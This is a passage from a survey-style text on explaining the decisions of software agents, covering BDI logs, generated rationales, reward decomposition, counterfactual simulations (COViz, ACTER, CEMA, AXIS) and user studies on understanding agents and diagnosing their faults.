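A tree shows what an agent could do, but an explanation also requires a record of what it did and which conditions held at the time. *The “Why did you do that?” Button*, by Koeman, Dennis and colleagues, describes how to keep such a record for agents written in Gwendolen, a BDI programming language. The system logs events such as the selection of a plan, the success of a condition or the execution of an action, and explains each event by an earlier one. For example, it might explain that the agent performed an action because it had selected a plan that included the action and the preconditions held. The user can then ask why the agent selected that plan. A dictionary written for each application translates the program's logical symbols into ordinary language. *Ex-Plan*, by Davies and Esfandiari, uses a similar record to answer contrastive questions about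 agents written in AgentSpeak, another BDI language.

Logging everything would slow the agent down and give the user too much detail. Koeman and colleagues build on earlier work which found that a log of changes to the agent's beliefs and goals is enough to reconstruct a run, with much less overhead than saving the agent's full state at every step. Even a modest log can be too literal, though. For example, the old Digitalis Advisor described adding a thyroid condition to one internal list and removing it from another. Swartout thought this description, though accurate, was more likely to confuse a doctor than to help one.

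Preferences are harder to record than beliefs. In Winikoff's example, the kitchen coffee is poor but free, while the shop coffee is good but expensive. "I prefer kitchen coffee to shop coffee" mostly restates the choice, so the listener has to guess that the agent was saving money. Developers can make the reason explicit by recording in the tree how each option affects what the agent values, as Winikoff and colleagues did in their earlier method.

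An agent may also choose a plan without preferring it. By default, a Gwendolen agent picks the first applicable plan listed in its program. If a developer drew this in the tree as a free choice, Winikoff's method would report a preference that the agent doesn't have. The method has a separate type of node for options that the agent considers in a fixed order, and for those it cites the failure of the earlier options. The developer has to use the right type, because the explanation is faithful only if the tree matches the program.

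Other reasons enter the program only if someone types them in. In *Modeling and Reasoning about Explanation Requirements using Goal Models*, Liaskos, Mylopoulos and colleagues plan explanations while designing the system, so that it collects the reasons it will later need. In their example of a meeting scheduler, the person who calls a meeting has to enter a reason for each potential participant, so the system can answer when Anita asks why she is on the list. The answer attributes the reason to that person, and the system doesn't check whether the reason is a good one.

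Their scheduler also has five prepared answers for why it used the telephone instead of a calendar to find out when someone was free. The recorded facts determine which one the user sees. One answer is that the choice went against the guidelines and the alternative was possible. This doesn't support the action, so it isn't strictly a justification, but it is very useful to someone looking for mistakes. Winikoff's method has no equivalent, because it records any open option the agent passed over as one it preferred less.

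### Rationales learned from what people say

Many agents, including most that learn from rewards, have no goal-plan tree. To explain their actions, developers can use reward decomposition, or they can train a second program to write what a person might have said in the agent's place.

Ehsan, Tambwekar and colleagues (2019), in *Automated Rationale Generation*, took the second approach with Frogger, an arcade game in which a frog crosses a road full of traffic and then a river on floating logs. They had 60 people play the game, which paused after each move while the player explained the move aloud. Software turned the speech into text, giving more than 2,000 moves with explanations. Ehsan and colleagues then trained a neural network, of a type common in machine translation, to turn a description of the game and the latest move into a sentence explaining the move.

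The "focused-view" network received only the seven-by-seven square of cells around the frog, while the "complete-view" network received the whole board. For the same move to the right, the focused-view network generated the explanation that there were cars to the left and in front. The complete-view network's explanation was that the frog would be more centred and have more time to react to cars from either side.

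Either sentence could pass for the agent's reason, but the network gets no information about how the agent picks its moves. Its input is the board, the frog's position, the move and the number of lives left. Two agents that made the same move in the same situation for different reasons would therefore get the same rationale. Ehsan and colleagues write that rationales "do not necessarily reveal the true decision making process", and that they are giving up accuracy for speed and for language that non-experts can follow. The researchers expect other methods to supplement the rationales when people need something more technical.

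Ehsan and colleagues tested the rationales on people, but the moves in the test came from human players, so no agent's reasoning was available for comparison. In the first study, 128 participants rated rationales for confidence, human-likeness, adequacy as a justification and understandability. Both the complete-view and focused versions scored better than rationales picked at random from the players' explanations and worse than the best human ones. Ehsan and colleagues acknowledge that the random baseline is easy to beat. In the second study, participants compared the two versions directly and imagined a companion robot that had just made a mistake. Forty-six preferred the complete-view style and 17 the focused style.

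One of the 46 participants wanted to see the steps that had led to the mistake, to "fix a problem within that reasoning". The rationale cannot show them, because it was not part of the reasoning. The complete-view rationale, which participants preferred, may also be the less faithful of the two versions. Ehsan and colleagues found that a reinforcement-learning agent could play Frogger well from a limited window around the frog. A complete-view rationale for such an agent could cite a distant log that the agent had no information about.

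A generated rationale might still mislead someone. A viewer who reads that the path was clear when a truck was coming will notice the error, but she won't know whether the agent missed the truck or the network generated a bad sentence. Language models can now write fluent rationales without a special set of recorded explanations, but fluency isn't evidence that a rationale is faithful.

### Faithful reports of mistaken beliefs and goals

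The hospital robot with the forgotten mark on its map gave an unfaithful justification because a separate program wrote it. Swartout saw a similar danger in explanations that programmers write in advance, since somebody can change the code without changing the text. A justification read from the robot's own record would include the belief that the short corridor was closed. The nurse could then check the corridor, find it open and report the fault.

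A faithful justification can still contain a false belief. If Ann has returned to her office and the coffee agent hasn't detected it, "Ann is not in her office" accurately reports what the agent believed, even though the belief is false. The method can't detect the error because its only information about Ann's office comes from the agent's beliefs. Koeman and colleagues define beliefs as information that may be incomplete or incorrect, and their log records incorrect beliefs in the same way as correct ones.

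The log can help find where a false belief came from. A doctor using HOW in MYCIN could trace a doubtful fact back to a rule or to an answer she had typed herself. *Explaining BDI Agent Behaviour Through Dialogue* (Dennis and Oren, 2021) sets out a more formal procedure, in which a person and an agent gradually tell each other what they think happened until they find where their beliefs, plans or records of outside events differ. This requires the person to have her own view of events, and it locates the disagreement without settling who is right.

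Mistaken goals and preferences are harder to catch. If the hospital robot had the wrong weight for a slip, a faithful justification that included the weight would repeat it, and nothing in the robot's program would show that it was wrong. Unlike the other methods, XPLAIN also gives reasons for the rules themselves. But those reasons come from the same medical facts the Writer used to create the advisor, so a mistake in the facts would affect both the dose and its explanation.

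## How agents predict the outcomes of actions they did not take

A justification can come from the agent's own program, but an outcome explanation requires predicting events that never took place. Some methods base the prediction on values the agent learned in training, and others run the alternative in a simulator.

### Predictions the agent already has

A reinforcement-learning agent often has a prediction for every action open to it, in the form of Q-values. The Q-value of an action *a* in a situation *s* is

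Q(*s*, *a*) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …].

R₁ is the reward for the action itself, and R₂, R₃ and so on are the rewards for the later steps, when the agent follows its policy again. E is the average over the possible random outcomes. The discount factor γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If the hospital robot loses one point for every minute of travel and γ is 0.9 per minute, its discounted loss is 2.7 points for three minutes and 5.2 for seven. The four-minute difference between the corridors therefore counts as only 2.5 points. A nurse who read these values as minutes would underestimate the delay.

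To produce a reward decomposition, designers divide the reward into types before training, and the agent learns a separate Q-value for each type. Amitai and colleagues' highway agents used one neural network with three outputs, for changing lanes, driving fast and keeping to the right-hand lane. The collision penalty had no separate output, so the display had no bar showing how much avoiding a crash affected the car's choices.

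A program can compare two actions by subtracting one set of bars from the other. *A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls this a reward difference explanation and gives an example that compares two robot speeds across four types of reward. Without discounting, the hospital robot's long corridor scores 4 points worse than the short one for time and 4.5 points better for slipping, so its total is half a point higher. If there are many types of reward, a minimal sufficient explanation lists only the fewest advantages that together outweigh all the disadvantages, which for the robot is slipping alone.

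These bars combine how likely an event is with how much weight the agent gives it. Reducing the risk of a slip by 9 percentage points is worth 4.5 points if each slip counts as 50 minutes, and so is reducing it by 22.5 percentage points if each slip counts as 20 minutes. A nurse who sees only the 4.5 can't tell whether the robot predicts a large risk or puts a large weight on a small one.

Surveys classify this hybrid differently. *Redefining Counterfactual Explanations for Reinforcement Learning* (Gajcin and Dusparic, 2022) lists it among methods that contrast an agent's objectives. The 2025 survey includes it among explanations by expected outcomes, a category in which the survey lists 16 works that describe future situations and 10 that describe future rewards.

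### Simulating the second-best action

Amitai and colleagues call their highway display COViz, short for "Counterfactual Outcome Visualization". It works as follows:

1. At each moment of a simulated drive, the program finds the agent's best action and its second-best action.
2. It saves the situation and makes the car take the second-best action once.
3. It returns control to the policy and records the next few situations, seven in the study.
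4. It goes back to the saved situation, makes the car take the best action, and moves on to the next moment.

One video shows both paths, with a red rectangle that separates from the agent's car as the alternative path diverges. Amitai and colleagues chose the second-best action because they considered it the most likely alternative and often the most informative for non-experts. The program could also use the worst action or one the user picks.

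The researchers ran 200 drives for each agent, which produced far more pairs of paths than anyone would watch. To select four per agent, they ranked situations by

|V(end of chosen path) − V(end of alternative path)|,

where V is the total future reward that the agent expects from a situation onwards. A large difference means that, by the agent's own estimate, the second-best action would have left it much worse off or, occasionally, better off.

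This ranking does not account for what happens before the end of each path. If the hospital robot's two paths both ran for seven minutes without a slip, the robot would have delivered the medicine on both, and the difference in V would be zero even though one delivery came four minutes earlier. The ranking also depends on V being roughly right. If V did not reflect the danger of tailgating, a near miss and a safe gap might get the same value, and the display could leave out the moments an engineer most needs to see.

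Another weakness, which Amitai and colleagues acknowledge, is that the program forces only one action, after which the agent may return to its original plan. They first tried selecting situations by the difference in Q-values between actions, but in those situations the agent had such a strong incentive to return that the two paths were almost identical.

In the hospital robot example, the length of the forced step can change the answer to the nurse's question, even when the question stays the same. Suppose the wet patch is towards the far end of the short corridor, and the program forces the robot to drive into that corridor for ten seconds. Carrying on would then count as another 7.83 minutes, including the penalty for risk, while turning back and taking the long corridor would count as 7.67. So the robot turns back, and the nurse sees a trip of seven minutes and 20 seconds with a 1% chance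 of slipping. If the forced step lasted 20 seconds, the two figures would swap and the robot would carry on. The nurse would then see a three-minute trip with a 10% chance of slipping.

Q-values have the same problem, because they also assume that the agent follows its policy after the first action. The earlier figures of −8 and −7.5 describe the two routes only if choosing a corridor counts as a single action. If the action were instead driving into the short corridor for ten seconds, its Q-value would be about −7.8, because the agent would then turn back and take the other corridor.

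### Alternatives described in plain language

Amitai and colleagues suggest forcing a whole sequence of actions instead of one. *TalkToAgent* (Kim, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents a system that does this and lets users describe the alternative in ordinary language. One language model interprets the question and chooses an explanation method. Others write any code the method needs, check it, help correct it and explain the resulting graphs. In the tests, the agent controls two pumps that feed four connected water tanks and tries to keep the lower two at target levels.

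A user can ask for a specific action, such as setting one pump to 2.5 volts. In the published example, the system holds the pump at that voltage for 200 seconds (ten of the agent's steps) and then returns control to the policy. A user can also ask for a different strategy, such as a controller that only switches between two settings. A language model then writes a program for that strategy, and the simulator runs it.

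The third option is to describe a style of behaviour, such as "more conservative". The system turns this into a number, α, and calculates each new voltage as

new voltage = last new voltage + α × (agent's original voltage − last new voltage).

Suppose the pump is at 4 volts and the agent raises it to 6. With an α of 0.3, the conservative version goes to 4.6 volts, then to 5.02, and so on. An α above 1 exaggerates the agent's changes. Kim and colleagues also tried the opposite of the agent's behaviour when the water in one tank was moving away from its target. The opposite voltages reduced that movement but worsened a similar one in the other tank, which helps to explain why the agent had accepted the movement in the first tank.

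On 90 questions that the researchers had prepared, GPT-4.1 chose the right type of explanation 97.5% of the time when its instructions included a few examples. The smallest model they tried did so 88.7% of the time. No operators took part, so the test measured whether the system sorts questions correctly, not whether its answers help anyone.

A system can also classify a question correctly but simulate a different alternative from the one the user meant. Here "conservative" means changing the voltage slowly, but an operator might mean keeping the tanks well short of overflowing. A nurse who asks what would have happened if the robot had been "more careful" could mean a slower speed or a different corridor. The system should therefore tell the user which alternative it simulated.

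### Average outcomes and replayed episodes

"What would have happened?" can be a question about what usually follows from an action or about one particular occasion. A program can answer the general question by averaging over chance events, but it has to answer the question about one occasion by replaying that occasion with a different action and the same chance events.

The average and the replay can give very different answers. Suppose the robot takes the short corridor on a wet day and falls because a worn wheel comes loose after two minutes. In a replay with the long corridor, the wheel would still come loose after two minutes. Judging by the average, which is a 1% chance of a slip in the long corridor, the other route would almost certainly have prevented the accident. The replay is therefore more useful for finding out what caused the accident, although someone choosing tomorrow's route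 would learn more from the average.

Gajcin and Dusparic (2024) use both in *ACTER*. Their program starts from a failure, such as a car crash, and looks for changes to the agent's last few actions that would have avoided it. They argue that counterfactual state explanations can't do this. In their example, two altered pictures show that a crashed car would have been safe in the lane to its left or right, but another vehicle was blocking the way to the left, so the car could only have moved right. A changed sequence of actions avoids this problem because it starts from a situation the agent was really in.

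ACTER assesses each sequence with two measures that match the two questions:

- Validity is a yes-or-no test. A sequence is valid if it avoids the failure when the program replays the episode with the original chance events.
- Stochastic uncertainty is the probability that the sequence avoids the failure when the program draws new chance events. Despite the name, a higher score is better.

Gajcin and Dusparic also prefer sequences whose changes to the original actions are few, small and recent. These aims conflict, so the program scores them separately. It starts with slightly altered copies of the original actions, then repeatedly mixes and mutates them. It accepts only valid sequences and favours those that no other sequence beats on every remaining measure. Among equally good sequences, it keeps those that least resemble the rest. The user therefore gets several options, such as slowing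 down or changing lanes.

The researchers tested ACTER on a simulated highway, where failure meant a collision, and on a simulated farm, where it meant the death of a tomato plant. The highway agent failed in 247 of 1,000 episodes and the farm agent in 62 of 2,000. ACTER searched the last five actions on the highway and the last ten on the farm, and found at least one valid sequence for 89% of the highway failures and all of the farm failures. Five simpler methods, which changed a single action at a moment that looked important, found one for 15% to 53% of the highway failures and 0% to 92% of the farm failures.

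The average stochastic uncertainty was 0.85 on the highway, so the changed actions avoided a crash in about 85% of redrawn traffic conditions. The original actions might also have avoided a crash in many of those conditions. If the hospital robot slips in the short corridor, for example, repeating the same action would avoid the slip nine times out of ten. The single-action methods scored between 0.61 and 0.76, which suggests that ACTER's sequences are better than simpler changes. But the results don't include a score for the original highway actions, so they don't show how much better the sequences are than no change.

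Gajcin and Dusparic don't explain the score of 0.0 on the farm. By their definition, it means that the changed actions would have saved the plant in the weather it actually had, but in none, or almost none, of the redrawn weather. The score is a poor one, not a sign of zero uncertainty, because higher scores count as better in that row of results. Their formula could also be read as requiring the plant to survive in every kind of weather, but elsewhere they describe the measure as the probability that the plant survives across the simulated conditions.

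ACTER may have scored 0.0 because it replays a fixed list of actions, so it can't give the plant more water when the new weather is hotter. But the researchers say that an earlier harvest often prevented the failure, and it is odd that this would never work in different weather, so there may also be an error in the simulation or the scoring. They describe ACTER as the best method on this measure in both tasks, although on the farm every other method that found a valid sequence also scored 0.0. Until someone explains the score, the farm results are best read as accounts of what would have saved those particular plants, not as advice for growing other plants.

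Anyone replaying an episode must also decide what counts as chance. Gajcin and Dusparic include the behaviour of other cars in this category and treat it as independent of what the agent does. Independence is a reasonable assumption for weather, since rain doesn't depend on how much someone waters a tomato, but a human driver would probably brake if the agent's car moved in front of them. A replay that repeated the driver's recorded movements exactly could show a crash that the driver would have prevented.

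### Turning simulations into verbal causes

COViz and ACTER leave the user to work out why the agent preferred its own action. *Causal Explanations for Sequential Decision-Making in Multi-Agent Systems* (Gyevnar, Wang and colleagues, 2024) presents CEMA, a system that uses simulated alternatives to explain this in words. CEMA follows a psychological theory that people explain an event by imagining similar situations and picking the factors that correlate most strongly with the event.

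Suppose a passenger asks why a self-driving car changed lanes. CEMA goes back to a time before the lane change and simulates 100 ways events could have continued. The car changes lanes in only some of them. CEMA finds the goal behind the action by comparing the average rewards for factors such as journey time and collisions between the simulations with and without a lane change, and picking the largest difference. In one scenario, it answered that changing lanes would decrease the journey time. It finds the circumstances that led to the action by fitting a simple statistical model that predicts from the other cars' behaviour whether the car will change lanes. When the passenger asked why changing lanes was faster, CEMA answered that the vehicle ahead would be slower.

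The first answer cites a goal, so by content it is a justification, although it comes from a comparison of predicted outcomes. The comparison depends on how far back the simulation starts. If simulations of the hospital robot start in the early morning, the floor might be wet in half of them and dry in the rest. The robot takes the long corridor whenever the floor is wet and the short one whenever it is dry. The chance of slipping is then 1% in both groups, so the long corridor seems to add four minutes without making the robot safer. CEMA reduces the risk of this mistake by starting just before the action when it compares rewards. For the robot, the floor would already be wet at that point. CEMA starts further back only when it looks for circumstances, because it then needs to find the link between wet floors and the long corridor.

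Gyevnar and colleagues first compared CEMA's answers with experts' explanations of four driving scenarios and judged that the causes matched, even after they added traffic to bring one scenario to 20 vehicles. They then had 54 participants watch animations of the scenarios and write their own explanations, and asked 200 others to rate a mixture of CEMA's explanations and the best human ones. The average rating was about 3.3 out of 5. CEMA's explanations scored 0.16 higher than the human ones, a difference that could be due to chance. When the researchers did not highlight which explanations were CEMA's, the difference was 0.22 and statistically significant.

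Participants who filled in a trust questionnaire after seeing the explanations also reported slightly more trust in self-driving cars than those who filled it in before. But they had all seen human explanations as well as CEMA's, and nobody tested whether the extra trust was deserved. The people who wrote the human explanations didn't know how the car's program worked either, so the ratings show that CEMA's explanations are about as convincing as good guesses by laypeople. The comparison with experts is better evidence that CEMA's explanations are correct, but it covers only four scenarios.

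CEMA considers whichever alternatives its simulations happen to produce. *Integrating Counterfactual Simulations with Language Models for Explaining Multi-Agent Behaviour* (Gyevnár, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) presents AXIS, a system in which a language model chooses the alternatives. The model can query the simulator about what a vehicle was doing at a certain time, add or remove a vehicle, or change how one behaves. After each result, it drafts an explanation and then chooses what to try next, for up to ten rounds.

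In one scenario, an orange car cuts in front of a blue one and slows down to turn right, and the blue car moves to the left lane. Without the simulator, GPT-4.1 wrongly explained that the orange car had moved ahead and created space. With the simulator, it explained that the blue car had changed lanes to avoid slowing down.

Gyevnár and colleagues tested AXIS with five language models on ten driving scenarios. A sixth language model, Claude 3.5, judged the explanations, and no people took part. Claude rated each explanation from 1 to 5 for agreement with an expert's account and used the explanation to predict the car's goal and next action. Without an explanation, it predicted 56% of goals and 53% of next actions correctly.

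| Model that wrote the explanation | Correctness, alone → with AXIS | Goals predicted | Next actions predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3.00 → 3.23 | 59% → 73% | 59% → 73% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 2.64 → 3.18 | 50% → 73% | 59% → 45% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 3.14 → 3.59 | 45% → 64% | 27% → 64% |
| o4-mini | 3.59 → 4.23 | 55% → 68% | 59% → 55% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.73 → 4.00 | 50% → 50% | 59% → 50% |

The correctness scores rose for all five models, but the comparison favours AXIS. AXIS produced an explanation in every round, and the researchers reported the one that the judge scored highest for correctness and preference combined. The models without the simulator did not produce a series of explanations to choose from. The results for prediction are mixed, since three of the five models became worse at helping the judge predict the next action. Most of the percentages have a standard error of about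 ten points, so many of the changes could be due to chance.

AXIS did worst in the cases where an explanation would have been most useful for finding mistakes. When another vehicle behaved irrationally, the language models mostly failed to account for it and never had the simulator make a vehicle break the rules. When a building hid a vehicle, they either missed its influence or treated every other vehicle as hidden too. Newer language models may do better, but a simulator can reveal a cause only if someone thinks to change it.

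### Choices that every method makes

Predicting what an alternative would have led to requires choosing the alternative action (the foil), how far ahead to look (the horizon), what the agent does after the foil, and where the predictions come from.

| Method | Foil | Horizon | After the foil | Source of predictions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward decomposition | Any available action | The whole future, usually discounted | The agent follows its policy | The agent's learned Q-values |
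| COViz | The second-best action | Seven situations in the study | The agent follows its policy | A driving simulator |
| TalkToAgent | Whatever the user describes | A chosen interval and some time after it | The agent follows its policy | A simulator of the tanks |
| ACTER | Changed actions that avoid a failure | The time of the original failure | Nothing, because the prediction ends there | The agent's environment, with chance events fixed or redrawn |
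| CEMA | Simulations without the action in question | The end of the simulated drive | The car's planner takes over | A model of how traffic may develop |
| AXIS | Changes chosen by a language model | The end of the simulation | The car's planner takes over | A driving simulator |

By default, COViz compares the agent's action with its second-best action, which may not be the alternative the user had in mind. With ACTER, the user starts with an unwanted outcome and doesn't need to suggest an alternative action, since they may not have one in mind.

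A short horizon can hide the main reason for a choice. If the hospital's simulation stopped after three minutes, the robot in the short corridor would usually have arrived while the one in the long corridor was still on its way. Even if the first robot fell, the nurse would not see the long delay that followed. ACTER has a related problem. Gajcin and Dusparic define validity by the situation at the end of the changed sequence, so a sequence that only postponed a crash by a moment could still count as valid. But Amitai and colleagues point out that with a longer horizon, the result depends more on later situations and less on the decision they want to explain.

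An agent may handle the foil worse than its own choices because it has had less practice. A robot that always avoids wet corridors, for example, may never have learned to slow down in one. If its policy takes over after the forced turn, the simulation might show a 10% chance of slipping, when a robot with more practice would have a 2% chance. So the prediction would be accurate for this robot but would overstate how dangerous the corridor has to be. An engineer who wanted to know whether the robot should learn to use the short corridor would need to simulate a policy with more practice in wet corridors.

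The source of the predictions limits which questions a method can answer. AXIS needs a simulator that can override what a vehicle does and then continue from there, which many training environments allow. Replaying a real event is harder because it also requires a record of the chance events that affected it. Gajcin and Dusparic could observe every chance event in their simulated worlds, and they leave to future work the case where only past data exist. A hospital could record how wet the floor was at nine o'clock, but if the robot never crossed that floor, there would be no record of how its wheels would have gripped it.

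## Experiments on understanding agents and finding their errors

A viewer may learn very little about an agent from a simulation, even one that predicts an outcome correctly, so researchers have also tested explanations on people. Most of these experiments measure how well people understand an agent, by asking them what it values or what it will do next. Only a few test whether people can find something wrong with an agent, which is a different task. A nurse who has learned that the hospital robot avoids wet floors could predict its route every day without noticing that someone had entered 50 minutes per slip instead of 20.

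### Inferring what an agent values

Amitai and colleagues tested COViz, their display of a car's chosen and second-best paths, on three agents that had different preferences but no faults. The first agent earned 8 points for keeping to the right-hand lane, 3 for changing lanes and 1 for driving fast. In the same order, the second earned 1, 5 and 8 points, and the third earned 5, 8 and 1.

The participants, most of whom said they knew little about AI, watched four scenes of each agent driving. They then answered questions such as whether the agent prioritized high speed or changing lanes, and could look back at the explanations while answering. In the first study, each person saw only one type of display. In the second, each person saw a different display for each agent, and the combined display always came last. The scores below are the average share of correct answers.

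| | Scenes only | COViz | Reward decomposition | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Study 1 (115 people) | 0.31 | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.64 |
| Study 2 (49 people) | not tested | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.63 |

In both studies, participants scored significantly higher with the combined display than with either explanation alone. Judging by the test statistic in the first study, a randomly chosen person with the combined display would outscore a randomly chosen person with COViz about 81% of the time, counting each tie as half a win. Practice could have raised the combined display's scores in the second study but not in the first, and its scores were almost the same in both. The differences between COViz and reward decomposition were small enough to be due to chance.

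These scores are hard to interpret because Amitai and colleagues don't say how well a guesser would do. Their sample question names two options, so a guesser should be right half the time, and they use a coin toss as the benchmark when describing an additional experiment. By that standard, people who saw only one kind of explanation did slightly worse than guessing, and people who saw neither did much worse. But the researchers also write that each explanation led to better-than-random answers. That would be true if chance were one in three, for example because the form offered "no difference" as a third answer.

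The 0.31 is too low to plausibly be bad luck. Assuming each of the 27 people in that group answered nine questions, one for each pair of rewards for each agent, coin tosses would have given an average between 0.44 and 0.56 about 95% of the time. So either the chance level was below 0.5 or the driving scenes misled people.

They may well have been misleading. Amitai and colleagues describe one agent as tricky because its favourite behaviour, changing lanes, went together with its second favourite, keeping right. They call it agent 1, but the description fits the points they list for agent 3. Chance was probably 0.5, since that follows from the published question. If so, only the combined display helped people do better than guessing, but if chance was one in three, each explanation helped a little by itself.

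Reward bars can also mislead, because they combine how often the agent expects a reward with the weight it gives that reward. Suppose the third agent changed lanes on a quarter of its steps and spent half its steps in the right-hand lane. It would earn an average of 2 points a step from changing lanes and 2.5 from keeping right. Someone who picked the taller bar would wrongly conclude that the agent gives more weight to keeping right.

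Only the combined display included bars for the action the car didn't take, as reward decomposition alone showed bars just for the action it took. People who saw both methods could therefore compare what the car gained with what it gave up. If the car accepted a large loss on speed for a small gain on keeping right, for example, they could learn something about its preferences. No group saw both sets of bars without the videos, so the improvement from 0.45 to 0.64 could have come from the videos, the extra bars or both.

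The results also depended on the choice of scenes. In the main studies, the researchers picked scenes in which the two paths ended in situations of very different value to the agent. When they instead used scenes typical of the agent's driving, people did about equally well with all three displays if the scenes were informative. If the scenes were less informative, only people with the combined display did better than chance.

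Participants did not seem to notice how little they had learned. In the first study, average confidence ranged from 3.80 to 4.04 out of 5 across the three kinds of explanation, with no significant differences. People who got 42% of the answers right were about as confident as those who got 64% right.

Of these experiments, this one comes closest to comparing outcome explanations with justifications. But reward decomposition is a hybrid of the two, so the small difference between it and COViz is little evidence of how a real justification would do. The result for the combined display is more useful, and it has a precedent in an experiment by Anderson and colleagues, which Amitai and colleagues cite. In that experiment, people described a strategy-game agent significantly better than a control group only when they had both reward bars and a map of the parts of the screen that most influenced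 the agent.

### Predicting an agent's next move

A person who understands an agent should be able to predict what it will do. Alabdulkarim, Singh and colleagues (2022), in *Experiential Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, used this as their test. Their method trains extra models, which they call influence predictors, alongside the agent. Each one learns how strongly a single source of reward, such as the goal or a dangerous object, affects each situation. For a source *c*, its training rule is

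U_c(*s*, *a*) = |reward from *c*| + γ × max U_c(*s′*, *a′*),

where *s′* is the next situation, γ is the discount factor and the maximum is over the next actions *a′*. The absolute value makes U_c a measure of strength, so a source of danger gets a high score just as a goal does. When a user asks why the agent didn't go another way, the program simulates both routes, compares the average influence of each source along them, and turns the differences into a sentence. In one example, the sentence warns that the lower route passes through regions influenced by dangerous blue obstacles and adds that going up feels safer.

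In the experiment, 81 people saw maps, predicted which way the agent would go, and then saw its real choice. One group then received an explanation of the kind just described. Another received the average Q-value of each route, which was 9.85 for one and 9.69 for the other in the published example. A third saw the agent's values as colours on the map, and a fourth received no explanation. Everyone then made another prediction.

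People given the experiential explanations did best, with odds of getting both predictions right about five times those of people given no explanation. Five times the odds means less than five times the success rate. If 30% of the group without explanations had got both right, for example, about 68% of the group with experiential explanations would have done so. The advantage over the groups given Q-values and coloured maps was not statistically significant, although the abstract says that people predicted better than with "other standard types of explanation".

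The reasons participants gave for their predictions suggest why the verbal explanations might have helped. Among those given experiential explanations, 71% used the kinds of information the explanation contained, such as the dangerous objects, compared with 28% for Q-values and 21% for coloured maps. Some people given Q-values assumed that the numbers measured distance to the goal. This is an easy mistake to make, because a reader can't see from the values 9.85 and 9.69 that the difference comes from a blue square.

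All three explanations rest on the same kind of forecast, so this experiment mostly compares ways of presenting expected consequences. It doesn't include a justification or a faulty agent. In a separate test in a more complicated game, the influence predictors' combined values differed from the agent's own by only about 3% on average, which is good evidence that the explanations reflect what the agent learned. But if the agent had learned to treat a harmless object as dangerous, the explanations would also present it as dangerous, and a person who believed them would still predict the agent's moves correctly.

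*RACCER* (2023) reports an experiment on how well people predict an agent's actions after seeing counterfactual state explanations. For each agent, participants saw ten situations, the agent's action in each, and altered situations in which it would have acted differently. They then predicted its action in ten situations shown without explanations. People predicted better after seeing altered situations from RACCER, a method that favours ones the agent could actually reach, than from *GANterfactual-RL* (2023), which uses a neural network to redraw the screen. Better counterfactual states therefore seem to help, but both groups saw the same general kind of explanation.

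*(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022) tests whether it helps to describe only the differences between two courses of action, by comparing such contrastive explanations of an agent's policy with complete ones. People often preferred the complete explanations, which were never worse, at least when they were of reasonable length. This may be because a list of differences leaves the reader to work out what the two courses have in common. The nurse can do this with two corridors, but it would be much harder with a policy that covers hundreds of situations. The result is a reason not to shorten explanations too eagerly, but it concerns how much an explanation covers, not whether it gives outcomes or reasons.

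### Diagnosing crashes

Gajcin and Dusparic used ACTER, their program for finding actions that would have prevented a failure, to explain the highway agent that crashed in about a quarter of its drives. Nobody had planted a specific fault in it.

Sixty people took part online, in two groups. Both saw ten crashes with explanations. One group learned which earlier action to change and what the car should have done instead. The other saw the same explanations without the alternative action. Both groups then saw new crashes, without explanations, and had to say which action to change and how. Each crash had only one correct answer. The researchers dropped one of the ten test questions because of a display error.

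| | Found the action to change | Found what to do instead |
|---|---|---|
| Shown the better action | 42.59% | 17.03% |
| Shown only which action to change | 42.22% | 18.5% |

If each group had 30 people, these figures correspond to 115 and 114 correct answers out of 270 on the first task, and 46 and 50 on the second. The groups scored practically the same, and the group that had seen what to do did slightly worse at working it out for a new crash. The experiment could still have missed a small benefit, because even if every answer were independent, the margin of error for the difference would be about eight percentage points on the first task and six on the second. The actual margin would be wider because each person gave nine answers.

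The result is weaker evidence against outcome explanations than it first appears, because both groups received part of one. Even the shorter version implies that a different action at that moment would have avoided the crash, so the experiment tests only the value of one added detail. It also had no group without explanations, so we don't know whether the ten examples taught either group anything.

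The test also measured what people had learned rather than whether they could use an explanation to solve the case it describes. The researchers had little choice, because people who still had ACTER's output could have copied the answer. But an engineer investigating a real crash would have the output in front of her, and she would also want to know why the policy failed. She couldn't learn that from "change lanes two steps earlier", because the same change could prevent the crash whether the car had misjudged a distance or put too much weight on speed.

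Participants who saw the better action were significantly more confident that they understood the agent, although they did no better on the test. Gajcin and Dusparic call this worrying and cite a similar finding by Celar and Byrne for systems that make single predictions. They suggest that the task may have been too complex for non-experts, who had to connect several actions with one outcome. They leave the question of whether experts would do better for later work.

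### Picking out an agent with a blind spot

The most impressive success at finding a fault came from counterfactual state explanations. Olson and colleagues trained one agent to play Space Invaders normally and another with its own ship hidden from it. The two scored about the same, and people could not reliably tell them apart by watching them play. Earlier attempts had produced flaws that viewers could easily spot. An agent with half the screen hidden played only in the other half, and one that couldn't see the bullets spent most of the game sheltering under the barriers.

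Sixty people who were not experts in machine learning watched each agent play one game. They knew that one agent had a faulty sensor, and they had to say which one and whether it was blind to the aliens, the bullets, the ship or the barriers. They then went through explanations for 20 screenshots, ten from each agent, and ticked the objects they thought the agent was paying attention to. Finally, they saw a tally of their ticks and answered the same questions again.

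For half of the participants, a neural network drew an altered screen on which the agent would have acted differently. For the other half, the program searched 25 million recorded frames for a similar moment at which the agent had acted differently.

| | Identified the faulty agent, before and after | Also named the fault, before and after |
|---|---|---|
| Generated screens (30 people) | 57%, then 90% | 0%, then 60% |
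| Recorded screens (30 people) | 63%, then 47% | 0%, then 17% |

Guessing both answers correctly has a 12.5% chance, so the 17% for recorded screens is close to guessing. The fall from 63% to 47% could also be due to chance. The second group is a useful control because it had the same second attempt and tally, so practice alone can't explain the first group's improvement. Recorded screens often differed from the original in many irrelevant ways, and several participants said they were confusing.

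The generated screens worked because the fault affected what the agent could detect. The flawed agent's choices did not depend on the ship's position, so the ship never moved in the altered screens. *GANterfactual-RL* shows the same pattern in its own images, where the ship stays in place even when the altered screen makes the flawed agent do the opposite of what it did before.

An outcome explanation would have shown what happened after a different move on the original screen. Since the flawed agent scored as well as the normal one, those results might have looked ordinary. The 90% success rate was for a third kind of explanation and a fault that particularly suits it, so it doesn't show that people would find faults as well with outcome explanations.

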